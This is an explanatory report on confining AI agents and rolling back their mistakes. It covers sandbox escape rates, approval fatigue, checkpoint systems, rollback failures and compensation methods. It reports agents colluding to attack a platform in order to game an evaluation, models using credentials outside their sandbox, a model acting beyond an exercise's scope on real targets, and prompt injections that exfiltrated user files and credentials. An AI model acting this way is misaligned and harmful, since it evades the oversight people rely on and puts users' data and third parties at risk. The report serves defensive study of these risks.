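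Isolation can also fail between agents. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large security evaluation with agents that it meant to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated with one another and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They appear to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. An agent with no permitted way to finish its task may keep looking for a gap for as long as it runs, which tests a barrier much more than an occasional mistake does.

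Models vary greatly in how often they exploit gaps in their confinement. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, so its behaviour in real use is harder to predict.

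Models reach outside the sandbox more often than they use something there. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios that Anthropic designed to tempt them. A Chinese news report on the same work, 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, gives a rate of 0.6% to 1.6% for use without reasonable justification, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The scenarios included a known weakness and a reason to exploit it, so these rates don't estimate how often agents escape in ordinary work.

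Models reached outside their sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic told them what kind of sandbox they were in, what was off limits, and that they should stop and report if they lacked access. These instructions take little effort to add and are worth including, but they change only what the model tends to do. An attacker, or a model that ignores the instructions, can still use the gap in the sandbox.

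### Harm inside the limits

A barrier can work as designed and still allow harm. Cowork's network rules had to permit traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product can't function without them. An outside security researcher showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make Claude upload the user's other files through those servers to an attacker's account. The network check covered only the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination grants access to every function available there. Its new check also requires each request to carry the credentials of the user's own session.

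Confinement can fail without any barrier breaking if the system's permissions are too broad for the task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

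The user can also request the harmful action. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 trials. A filter that checks whether an action matches the user's wishes would have little basis for blocking it, since the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak, namely blocking the connection and keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't access them.

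The billing agent could do similar damage without an attacker. If it can issue refunds and misreads the ledger, it may refund the wrong customers, and its permissions will allow every request. Narrower rules reduce this harm, but they can't eliminate it without also blocking some correct refunds.

### Limits that people loosen

Limits obstruct useful work, so operators face pressure to relax them. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and its developers get more done. The company argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, the benefits lost by not using them start to outweigh the risk.

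The need for reliability creates the same pressure. In the first version of Cowork, the loop that runs the model was inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept running code inside. It judged that this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controlled which files and connections the agent's code could reach.

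That was a considered change by people who knew what the barrier was for. The engineer with the billing agent, by contrast, is acting under pressure. The read-only account blocks a legitimate correction to a customer record and customers are complaining, so the engineer takes the quickest remedy and gives the agent full write access. Nobody remembers to withdraw it afterwards, and a month later the agent starts another job with rights that no one would have granted for it. It would be better to give the agent a temporary permission that covers one column of the affected records and expires when the job ends. This takes longer to set up, so the operator is likely to do it only if they have prepared for it.

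### Approval out of habit

Approval prompts are meant to have a person check each risky step. Anthropic says that Claude Code users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew, and that this became apparent within weeks. It found that users approved about 93% of prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless, but someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to read the next one closely.

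Anthropic added the process sandbox to Claude Code partly so that the agent would ask for permission less often. Inside the sandbox, the agent can write to its workspace without asking, but it has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, so the user has fewer decisions to make, and those that remain are more likely to matter.

Another approach is to give the routine decisions to a model, which avoids the lapses in attention that people can have during repetitive review. Claude Code's "auto mode" checks actions before they run and catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Because it misses the rest, it works best combined with a sandbox.

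Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. In effect, they have replaced a confining check on each step with watching for trouble and stepping in. This demands less of their attention, but an engineer who stops the billing agent at step 41 still needs a way to recover the records it deleted at step 40.

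## How is an agent returned to an earlier checkpoint?

After stopping the billing agent, the engineer can recover only what is inside the recovery boundary, the set of things a rollback restores. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems and found three kinds of boundary, depending on whether a checkpoint mainly saves the agent framework's own records, the files in a workspace, or a whole virtual machine.

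### Records, files or the whole machine

In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain for building agents, a developer writes the agent's workflow as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a model call or a tool call. LangGraph runs the nodes in rounds and saves a checkpoint after each round. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that a checkpoint holds the workflow's current data, such as messages and intermediate results, and the names of the nodes due to run next. A workflow that runs node A and then node B produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, one after A and one after B. The developer can have LangGraph store each checkpoint before the next round starts, or store changes only when the run ends, which is faster but loses all the intermediate states if the run crashes partway through.

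The developer picks a checkpoint and resumes from it. According to LangChain's *Use time travel*, LangGraph skips the earlier nodes, whose results it already has, and reruns the later ones, including any model calls and requests to outside services. The new results may differ, which helps if the first attempt went wrong, but a refund the agent issued after the checkpoint may go out twice. The developer can also change the saved data first, for example to remove the agent's false conclusion about duplicate customers. LangGraph then starts a new branch and keeps the original history. Returning to a checkpoint doesn't undo changes to files, so if node B edited the billing code, the edits remain after the workflow returns to node A.

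Cline is a coding agent that runs inside a programmer's editor. After each edit or command, it commits every project file to a "shadow" Git repository separate from the project's own, according to Cline's *Checkpoints*. When something goes wrong, the user picks a checkpoint and can restore the files, delete the later messages, or do both. Restoring only the files is useful when the discussion was productive but the code broke, though the conversation will still describe edits that no longer exist.

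Cline's checkpoints cover edits to project files, but not changes a command makes to files elsewhere on the computer or requests it sends to a server. Cline's documentation presents checkpoints as a reason to let the agent work without approval, since "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero", but this is roughly true only of edits to project files. A user who turns off approval prompts because of the checkpoints still needs a sandbox or permission limits for commands that do more than that.

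Other coding agents handle checkpoints slightly differently. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that Gemini CLI restores the files and the conversation together, then proposes the original tool call again so that the user can run it, change it or ignore it. The feature is off by default. Hermes, another agent that Wu, Li and colleagues studied, saves a checkpoint before a file changes instead of afterwards. By default it keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and leaves out files larger than 10 MB. Claude Code skips certain linked files when it restores a checkpoint, and Anthropic advises users to keep using ordinary version control for permanent history.

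E2B, a company that rents out cloud sandboxes, takes snapshots of a virtual machine's files and memory, including its running programs. The developer's software requests a snapshot at a point it chooses, such as just before a risky database change. E2B briefly pauses the machine to take it, which drops any open connections. To roll back, the developer starts a new machine from the snapshot, and the saved programs resume from where they were. The original machine keeps running, so the developer also has to shut it down to stop anything the agent left running there.

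The three systems would restore different things for the billing agent. For E2B, the table covers the case where the agent's code and test server are in the E2B machine.

| What the agent changed | LangGraph | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and place in the workflow | Restored | Restored if the user chooses | Restored if the harness runs inside the machine |
| Source code in the project folder | Not restored | Restored | Restored |
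| Software installed outside the project folder | Not restored | Not restored | Restored |
| Memory of a running test server | Not restored | Not restored | Restored |
| The company's customer database | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |

None of the three would recover the deleted customer records, because the real database is outside every boundary. The engineer needs a separate copy of the database. Alternatively, the *Planarian* system (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends checkpoints to some outside services by recording an action that offsets each change.

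### Keeping files and running programs in step

A checkpoint should include running programs as well as files, although saving a whole machine takes longer than copying a few files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only one can leave the two inconsistent. If a rollback restores the files while a program keeps running, the program's memory may hold file contents that are no longer on the disk. If it restores the program but not the files, the program resumes with files that have changed since the checkpoint.

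Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, tested recovery by crashing agents partway through command-line tasks. Restoring only the conversation led to correct recovery in 8% to 13% of tasks, and restoring the files as well raised this to 28% to 42%. Their own system, which also restores running programs, recovered correctly every time. Because the tests used crashes rather than mistakes by the agent, they measure how much state each method misses, but not whether an agent that has made a bad decision would make a better one the second time.

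Both papers also greatly reduce the overhead of complete checkpoints. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint, which in its tests averaged about 12% of a program's memory and 0.005% of the files per step. It takes about 11 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 2 to restore one, compared with about 1,072 and 425 for E2B's software on the researchers' own machines. Crab saves less often, because it monitors what each turn does to the operating system, and more than 75% of turns change nothing that recovery would need. With overhead this low, a harness can keep a usable checkpoint for almost every step, and the harder problem is choosing which one to return to.

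### How AgentRewind chooses a checkpoint

AgentRewind, a recovery system from August 2026, leaves the choice to the agent. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe it as a layer of software between the agent and its workspace. Each time the harness calls the model, AgentRewind saves a pair

d = (c, s)

where c is the agent's context at that moment and s is the state of the workspace files. It keeps the file copies in a private Git repository outside the workspace.

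The agent has two tools for going back. The first lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what the model wrote after each one, which tools it used and which files changed. The agent picks a checkpoint and passes it to the second tool with a note about what it has learned, such as which assumption was false and what to try instead. AgentRewind then ends the current run and restores the files and the context from that checkpoint. It adds the note, along with any from earlier rewinds, to the restored context, and the model continues from there. The steps before the checkpoint come from a log, so AgentRewind doesn't run them again or resend any requests made in them.

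The note solves a problem that Guo and colleagues also describe. If an agent keeps its full history after a rollback, the history may mislead it about the current state of its files, but without that history it loses the evidence of what failed. *Planarian* instead stores the outcomes of earlier attempts alongside each checkpoint, outside the state it restores, so a user or the harness can read them too.

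In the earlier example, a rollback to step 30 brought back the billing agent's mistaken notes along with the customer records. AgentRewind would also have a checkpoint from just before step 12, where the agent misread the customer table. The agent could return there with a note that similar-looking rows belong to different customers, but it must first trace the problem back to step 12. AgentRewind also restores only the workspace folder, so the records in the company's database would still be missing. Some of the folder's contents may not be restored either. For instance, if the folder is a Git repository, AgentRewind restores its files but not its commit history.

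### Results on MettleBench

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks that they built from existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements that the agent must satisfy together. In one task, the agent must purge leaked passwords from a code repository's history and recover coworkers' lost work, which survives only as commits that no branch points to. If the agent purges the history first, it permanently destroys that work.

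When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first failure, and the agent can then try again. A run ends when the work passes every check or when five submissions in a row fail the same check. Every task in the benchmark can be solved without rollback.

The researchers compared four strategies, running each three times:

| Strategy | What it does | Success, GPT-5.4 | Success, GPT-5.4 mini |
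|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carries on from the current state after a failure | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | Returns to the original files with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | Can return to any listed checkpoint with a note | 87.8% | 51.2% |
| Safety review | Carries on after a failure, but a monitor checks every action first | 34.1% | 36.2% |

With GPT-5.4, restarting achieved more than half of AgentRewind's gain over continuing. With the smaller model, AgentRewind's lead in task success over restarting wasn't statistically significant. But restarting is less dependable. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of 89 tasks, it succeeded on 70.8% of them, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 83.1% for AgentRewind.

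One task shows why going back only part of the way can help. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and produce a catalogue of image files without altering six deliberately damaged ones. The agent that carried on repaired the library, but then ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting and overwrote the damaged files, which it couldn't recreate exactly. For the restarting agent, each restart restored the original files but erased its repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the point just before the catalogue step, and used the correct setting. It kept its repairs and passed every check.

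The researchers also removed parts of AgentRewind one at a time. When it restored the context but not the files, success with GPT-5.4 fell from 87.8% to 43.9%. Without the note, success fell to 51.2%. An agent that never rewinds succeeded 62.2% of the time, so a partial rewind can be worse than none. This is probably because the agent's context doesn't match its files in the first case, and in the second it has no record of what failed and may repeat it. Restoring the files but not the context lowered success less, to 65.9%.

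In a further test, the researchers took 50 runs that had already failed under the first strategy and continued each one twice from the same point, once with AgentRewind and once without it. They prompted both versions to try a different approach. The agent completed 30% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 8% without it. This is the fairest test of recovery because both versions started from the same damage, but 35 of the 50 runs still failed with every checkpoint available.

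### Why the safety review did badly

Safety review is the only confining mechanism in the comparison. A separate model with about four billion parameters judged each proposed action, and the harness blocked any action the model rated unsafe. This cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 34.1% but made little difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

These figures measure task success, not harm prevented. If an agent overwrites an important file and then rewinds, MettleBench counts the task as a full success, even though the file was wrong for a while. A monitor that blocks the overwrite gets no credit unless the agent also finishes the task. In one of the researchers' examples, the monitor did what an operator would want and blocked a change to a reference file that the agent had been told to leave alone.

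This monitor was also strict. It blocked an action whenever its own reply was unreadable. Its instructions listed destroying repository metadata as unsafe, although at least one task required the agent to rewrite a repository's history. The result is good evidence that a strict monitor can obstruct legitimate work, but it doesn't justify removing checks on payments or emails, which AgentRewind can't reverse.

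### Who decides to go back

In most systems, a person or the harness starts a rollback. Guo and colleagues compared nine earlier systems and found that only one fully supported recovery by the agent itself. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that agents with a rollback tool finished up to 29% sooner than agents that tried to clean up with ordinary commands.

After each failed submission in MettleBench, feedback from an outside check prompts the agent to decide whether to repair its current work or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such checks to identify stalled work. A company's software tests can serve as these checks, but only for failures that someone thought to test for. The billing agent mistakes what it is deleting for duplicates, so it has no reason to rewind, and the tests for the billing code may all pass.

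The *Rollback-Induced Reflection* method reduces this dependence on the agent's own judgement. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats recovery as three decisions: when to review the agent's work, where to resume, and what to keep.

A review takes place when the agent asks for one or when a set number of steps has passed. The agent's request doesn't restore anything. It gives a reason, and a reviewer then looks at the goal, the steps so far and warning signs such as repeated actions. The reviewer either orders a rollback or lets the agent continue and rates how urgent the next review is, from 0 to 1. The number of steps until that review is

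L = L_min + (1 − urgency) × (L_max − L_min)

With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, a review comes after 6 steps at an urgency of 0.5 and after 4 steps at an urgency of 1.

If the reviewer orders a rollback, a selector finds the stretch of steps that probably caused the failure. Within that stretch, it looks for the latest checkpoint at which the cause was absent. For the billing agent, the checkpoint at step 39 still has all the customer records, but it contains the false belief that led to the deletion. Step 1 is free of that belief, but returning there would discard 11 steps of sound work. The best choice is the checkpoint just before step 12.

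The method then keeps what is still true after the rollback. Its memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure, but nothing about the agent's current state. For example, it would keep the fact that similar rows can belong to different customers, but not a note that the new billing code is installed, because the rollback may have removed that code.

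Yu and colleagues also prove that the best policy with a free choice of checkpoints succeeds at least as often as the best policy with a restricted choice. The proof is simple, since the freer policy can always copy the restricted one, but it doesn't show that a real selector will choose well.

Their experiments test that more directly. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 76.75% of tasks with the full method. Success was 73.43% when only the agent could ask for reviews, and 74.54% when reviews came only at fixed intervals. Combining the agent's requests with fixed intervals lowered success to 69.00%, even though it produced more reviews and rollbacks than the full method. The gaps are too small to rank the triggers with confidence, but they suggest that extra reviews don't help by themselves. The method also seems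 to need both the memory and the rollback, because success was about 70% with either alone.

In these experiments, the reviewer was the same model as the agent and read the same history. This rules out a stronger model as the source of the gains, but it's a weakness for safety because a planted instruction that misled the agent could also mislead the reviewer.

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, require that whatever pushes an agent off its task must not influence the module that diagnoses the departure. They call any such departure drift, including a sudden one caused by an attacker. Their recovery module is a separate model with about two billion parameters, trained for the job, so an operator can add it without retraining the main agent.

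The module starts at the step that an outside detector flagged as the likely start of the drift, and works backwards. At each step, it checks whether the agent's action served the task. If not, it lists any changes the agent made to outside systems and uses the documentation to determine whether they are reversible. It stops only after several sound steps in a row, because a drifting agent may briefly appear to be back on track. It then either rolls the conversation back to before the drift or passes the case to a person.

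After a rollback, a clean conversation is usually enough if the drift came from a random slip. If it came from a malicious email that is still in the inbox, the agent will read the email again, so the module also adds a warning.

The researchers tested the module on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, by inserting instructions that diverted the agent to a different task. A one-off instruction cut GPT-4o's average task completion from 35.3% to zero when there was no recovery. The trained module raised it to 27.5%, while the same small model without the training left it at zero. When the malicious text stayed in the environment, the result depended more on the agent. With the module's warning, GPT-4o reached 35.0%, compared with 42.5% without an attack. The weaker GPT-4o mini reached only 7.5%, compared with 20.0%, because it often failed to use the warning.

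The models are old and the set of tasks is small, but the results show that a small separate model can often trace back past an instruction that completely derailed the agent. They don't establish that the module meets its own requirement, because the planted instructions targeted the main agent, and an attacker who knew about the module could write one for it as well. The module also depends on the outside detector for its starting point.

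For now, the module rolls the agent back only if the agent did nothing but read during the drift. If the agent sent a message, moved money or deleted a record, the module writes a report and leaves the repair to a person, even when it has classified the change as reversible.

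## What does a rollback leave unrepaired?

A rollback does not change anything outside the recovery boundary, so the parts it restores may no longer match the rest. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues show that this can happen even when the checkpoint is undamaged and the rollback software works as designed.

A rollback should preserve what some researchers call execution continuity, meaning that the agent's data, decisions, assumptions and outside effects fit together afterward as they could have in a valid run with no rollback. A rollback can break continuity by combining states that could never have existed at the same time. It can also restore a state that is valid in itself but allows a step that no uninterrupted run would allow, such as using one approval for two payments.

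### Five ways a correct rollback can go wrong

A checkpoint may omit internal state that the agent needs to continue safely. Suppose an agent checks a deployment manifest, a file that lists what to install on a server, and records that the manifest is valid. The checkpoint includes this record but not the temporary workspace that holds the manifest. After a crash, the harness restores the record and rebuilds the workspace from a template, so the agent may deploy an unchecked manifest. The omitted state can also be newer than the restored state, as with the later file edits that LangGraph leaves in place.

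A complete checkpoint can still be inconsistent if its parts were saved at different times. For example, an agent might repair a vulnerable file, test it and note in its conversation that the tests passed. If a rollback then restores the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the repair, the agent may submit the vulnerable file without testing it again.

The outside world may change after the harness saves a checkpoint. For example, an agent might save a list of employees allowed to receive confidential documents, and one of them then leaves the company. A rollback would bring back the old list, and the agent would send the next document to a former employee. Vague wording makes such mismatches more likely. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in their test runs whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, most often "now" and "current state". Saving an exact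 time or version number would avoid some of these errors.

When an agent rolls back to a checkpoint and repeats the steps that followed, it may get different results. Suppose an agent tests new software with a random sample of the available tests. One test in the sample reveals a defect, but the agent crashes before it saves the result. After the rollback, it draws a sample without that test, and the defective software passes. Each further rollback would give defective software another chance to pass.

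Finally, a rollback can leave the agent without a record of an external effect. For example, an agent might request a new access key from a cloud service and crash before recording it. After the rollback, the agent requests another key and manages only that one. The first key still works, but nobody is tracking it. If the unrecorded effect is a payment, the agent may pay twice.

### How common the failures are

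Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, including CrewAI, a framework for coordinating several agents. For each of the 1,735 runs, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own rollback feature and recorded which failures occurred.

| Failure | All runs | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 67.2% | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% |
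| Inconsistent saved state | 28.2% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% |
| Changed outside world | 11.4% | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| Different replay | 67.7% | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% |
| Forgotten external effect | 2.3% | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | under 1% |

E2B had no missing or inconsistent internal state because its snapshots save files and running programs together. Inconsistent states appeared only in Hermes and Cline, which handle files and conversations separately. Hermes restores the files from whichever checkpoint the user picks, but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. CrewAI had no outdated assumptions about the outside world because it saved its checkpoint at the start of the task, before the agent had formed any. Rolling back to that checkpoint also discards all the agent's work on the task, so a low rate of these problems isn't always a good sign.

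These figures don't mean that two-thirds of rollbacks cause harm. The researchers count a state as "security-relevant" if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, so the category includes ordinary mistakes as well as security breaches. They also chose checkpoints at random, whereas an engineer would look for a good one. An engineer who rolls an agent back after a mistake also usually wants the second attempt to go differently.

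The 2.3% rate for forgotten external effects is low mainly because few of the tasks had lasting effects on outside services. Most involved local files, databases or simulated settings. The rate could be much higher for an agent that routinely issues refunds.

### What a wrong record costs the agent

As the AgentRewind tests suggested, an agent whose records don't match the world is also less likely to finish its job. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured this in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They then varied whether the change was really there and whether the agent's history reported success or failure. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continued from each combination, with these average success rates:

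| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |

If a rollback restores the database but not the conversation, the history records a change that no longer exists, which is the worst combination. Rolling back only the conversation is closer to the 38% case, although a missing record isn't quite the same as a false report of failure. The researchers repeated the test with six more models, and an accurate history had a statistically clear advantage in seven of the eight models tested.

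In a separate test, the researchers left an agent's mistake in place and added a note identifying it and giving the correct value. The model that took over got 66% of the remaining items right, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show, falsely, that the agent had entered the correct value, the score fell from 50% to 44%. The note and the rewritten history also differed in position and apparent author, so the gap may not be entirely due to one being true and the other false. Still, after a partial rollback, it seems better to tell the agent what is still wrong than to remove the mistake from its history.

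### Why better timing isn't enough

If the harness saves its records early enough to prevent forgotten effects, it risks recording effects that never happened. Suppose the company owes a customer $40, and the billing agent asks the payment provider for a refund. If the harness records the refund after sending the request, a crash between the two steps can leave the refund paid but unrecorded, and the restored agent pays another $40. If it records the refund first, a crash before it sends the request leaves a record of a refund that the customer never received.

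Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, both with the action before the record and with the record first. They interrupted each workflow between the two steps, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Ninety workflows failed when the action came first, and 93 failed when the record did. Changing the order therefore replaced one error with another. Because the researchers caused every interruption, these figures don't measure how often such crashes happen.

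*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a case of the output commit problem, long studied in distributed computing. Rolling a system back doesn't undo what it has already sent to the outside world. Before sending any output, the system must therefore make sure that no later recovery will return it to a state in which it hasn't sent that output.

### Making repeated requests harmless

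Programs usually prevent double payment by attaching an idempotency key, a unique code, to each request, which the provider stores with the result. Suppose the refund request carries the code R-17, and the harness crashes after the provider has paid. When the restored program sends the request again with the same code, the provider recognises it and returns the original receipt, so the customer receives the $40 only once.

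A service can recognize a repeated request only if it carries the same identifier as the original. An ordinary program can usually repeat its steps exactly after a rollback, but a language model may write a different request. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output even when its randomness setting is zero. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for repeated identifiers. They restored the agent to a checkpoint just before a transfer that had already gone through. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials, but in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

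To prevent this, the harness, rather than the model, could create the identifier. If the harness derives it from the number of the duplicate charge, every request to refund that charge will carry the same identifier, however the agent words the request. The provider must still support identifiers and keep them for long enough. Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on outside services in all the recovery systems they compared, none of which removes the need to check what those services have already done.

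Single-use approvals have a similar weakness. Suppose a manager gives the agent a code that authorises one deletion. If the agent uses the code and the harness then rolls the agent back to the moment after it received the code, the agent has the code again but no record of using it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept its own list of used codes rejected every reuse. The list works because it is outside the agent's recovery boundary.

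Developers have already encountered problems with the side effects of tool calls. Zheng and colleagues found reports of them in 12 agent frameworks, including repeated emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n, a workflow automation tool. None of the 12 ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

The proposed remedy, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as times and identifiers. If the billing agent requests the $40 refund again, ACRFence returns the original receipt without contacting the provider. If the agent requests a refund for someone else, ACRFence blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work.

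The researchers haven't yet built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes. For instance, if the company owes the same customer two separate $40 refunds, the model might wrongly classify the second as a repeat.

### Holding effects back until the work passes its checks

Another approach is to delay the refund until the agent's finished work has passed validation. Cordon, the system that keeps an agent's file changes in a provisional copy, puts payments, messages and other outside actions in an outbox. Each entry includes the destination, the content, a request identifier and a link to the earlier results that led to it. Cordon then validates the task as a whole and releases or cancels the entries.

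If the harness rolls the billing agent back before the waiting refund is released, Cordon cancels it. The agent's second attempt puts a new refund in the outbox, so the provider receives only one request, even if the agent words the new refund differently.

A crash can still happen between sending the refund and recording that it went out, but Cordon's own code now handles this gap, and unlike a language model, it can reuse the stored identifier exactly. After a crash, Cordon resends a refund only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it marks the case for audit or compensation. The customer may wait longer for the money, but a delay is usually easier to put right than a double payment.

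Validating the whole task can also reveal harm that isn't visible in any single step. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads system logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares to post the summary in a chat channel. Each step is routine, but together they could leak the key. In tests on 45 workflows with such risks, an unprotected agent produced the unsafe effect every time, while Cordon prevented all 45. Versions of existing defences prevented 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26.

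The researchers designed these workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon addresses and also built the versions of the existing defences. The result therefore shows that Cordon works as intended, but not that it would catch every unsafe effect in ordinary use.

Cordon can hold back only the actions it can observe. If an unsupported plugin contacts a service directly, Cordon must either block the plugin or allow an effect it can't undo. Holding actions back also adds delay. When a person approved every risky task, the average duration rose from about 26 seconds to 31. Some outside actions can't be delayed, because the agent may need their results, such as a booking reference, before it can plan the next step.

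### Compensating for what has already happened

Once the second refund has gone through, the company can only offset it with a new action. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method called a saga for jobs that take too long to run as a single database transaction. A saga divides the job into steps and gives each one a compensating step. If the fourth step fails after three have succeeded, the system runs

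T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

where C₃ offsets T₃, and so on back to the start. The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this method to language-model agents. In its main example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the flight home is no longer available, the system cancels the other four bookings in reverse order, starting with the Cologne hotel. It needs the booking references, prices and cancellation terms to do this, so it saves them as it makes each booking. These records belong outside the recovery boundary, because the system couldn't cancel the bookings if a rollback erased them.

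For the double refund, the compensating step is to charge the customer $40. But if the rollback erased the record of the first refund, the agent has no evidence that there were two. The harness could find the extra payment by comparing the provider's list of transactions with the company's ledger. Even then, the charge may fail if the customer has closed the account.

Compensation also doesn't make the job look as if it never happened. Chang and Geng accept that other people and programs may see a saga's intermediate states and act on them. A traveller may lose a cancellation fee, and a customer who sees two refunds may spend both.

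Someone also has to decide which action compensates for each step. SagaLLM uses a language model for this. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that the model may choose the wrong action or give it the wrong details. Their system, RAC, logs every tool call and looks for the compensating action in the tool's definition, then in the developer's settings. It uses a model only if neither contains one. When a tool call fails, RAC retries it if the error seems temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest. On complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 times better than model-planned recovery in both running time and tokens used.

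RAC has its own weaknesses. If it can't find a compensation for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects, which would be wrong for most emails. If a compensation fails, RAC reports the error to the user. Its retries could also issue a refund twice if the first refund went through just before the connection timed out. RAC would need a request identifier to make such a retry safe.

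Weeks may pass before anyone notices that an agent relied on a bad record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the billing agent misread one page of the ledger, the engineer could use these links to list the refunds based on that page and compensate for only those. Research on such repairs is still limited. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey include any rollback mechanism.

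### Knowing in advance what can be undone

Operators could avoid some of this work if they knew how reversible each action was before the agent took it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five levels of reversibility, called Reversibility Classes, in *Can You Undo It?*. They assigned a level to each of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

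| Level | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act freely | 333 | Read from a database |
| R1 | The exact earlier state can return | Act, then notify | 31 | Save a version in Git |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 | Create a database table |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 | Clear Git's list of changes to save |
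| R4 | Nothing can reverse or offset the effect | Never act without approval | 115 | Run a write command on a database |

An action qualifies as R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent has authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. A public post therefore doesn't qualify, even if the agent can delete it. The level can also depend on precautions. An operator may treat an edit to a private file as R1 if the harness saves a copy first, but saving a copy doesn't make a payment reversible.

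The labels are still drafts. The two researchers prepared them with help from AI, and one of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of the 148 reviewed ratings, 75 matched the original labels, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The disagreements were often about how much to assume, for example whether an outsider might see a change. An operator could use the list as a starting point, but should check the label of any tool that matters.

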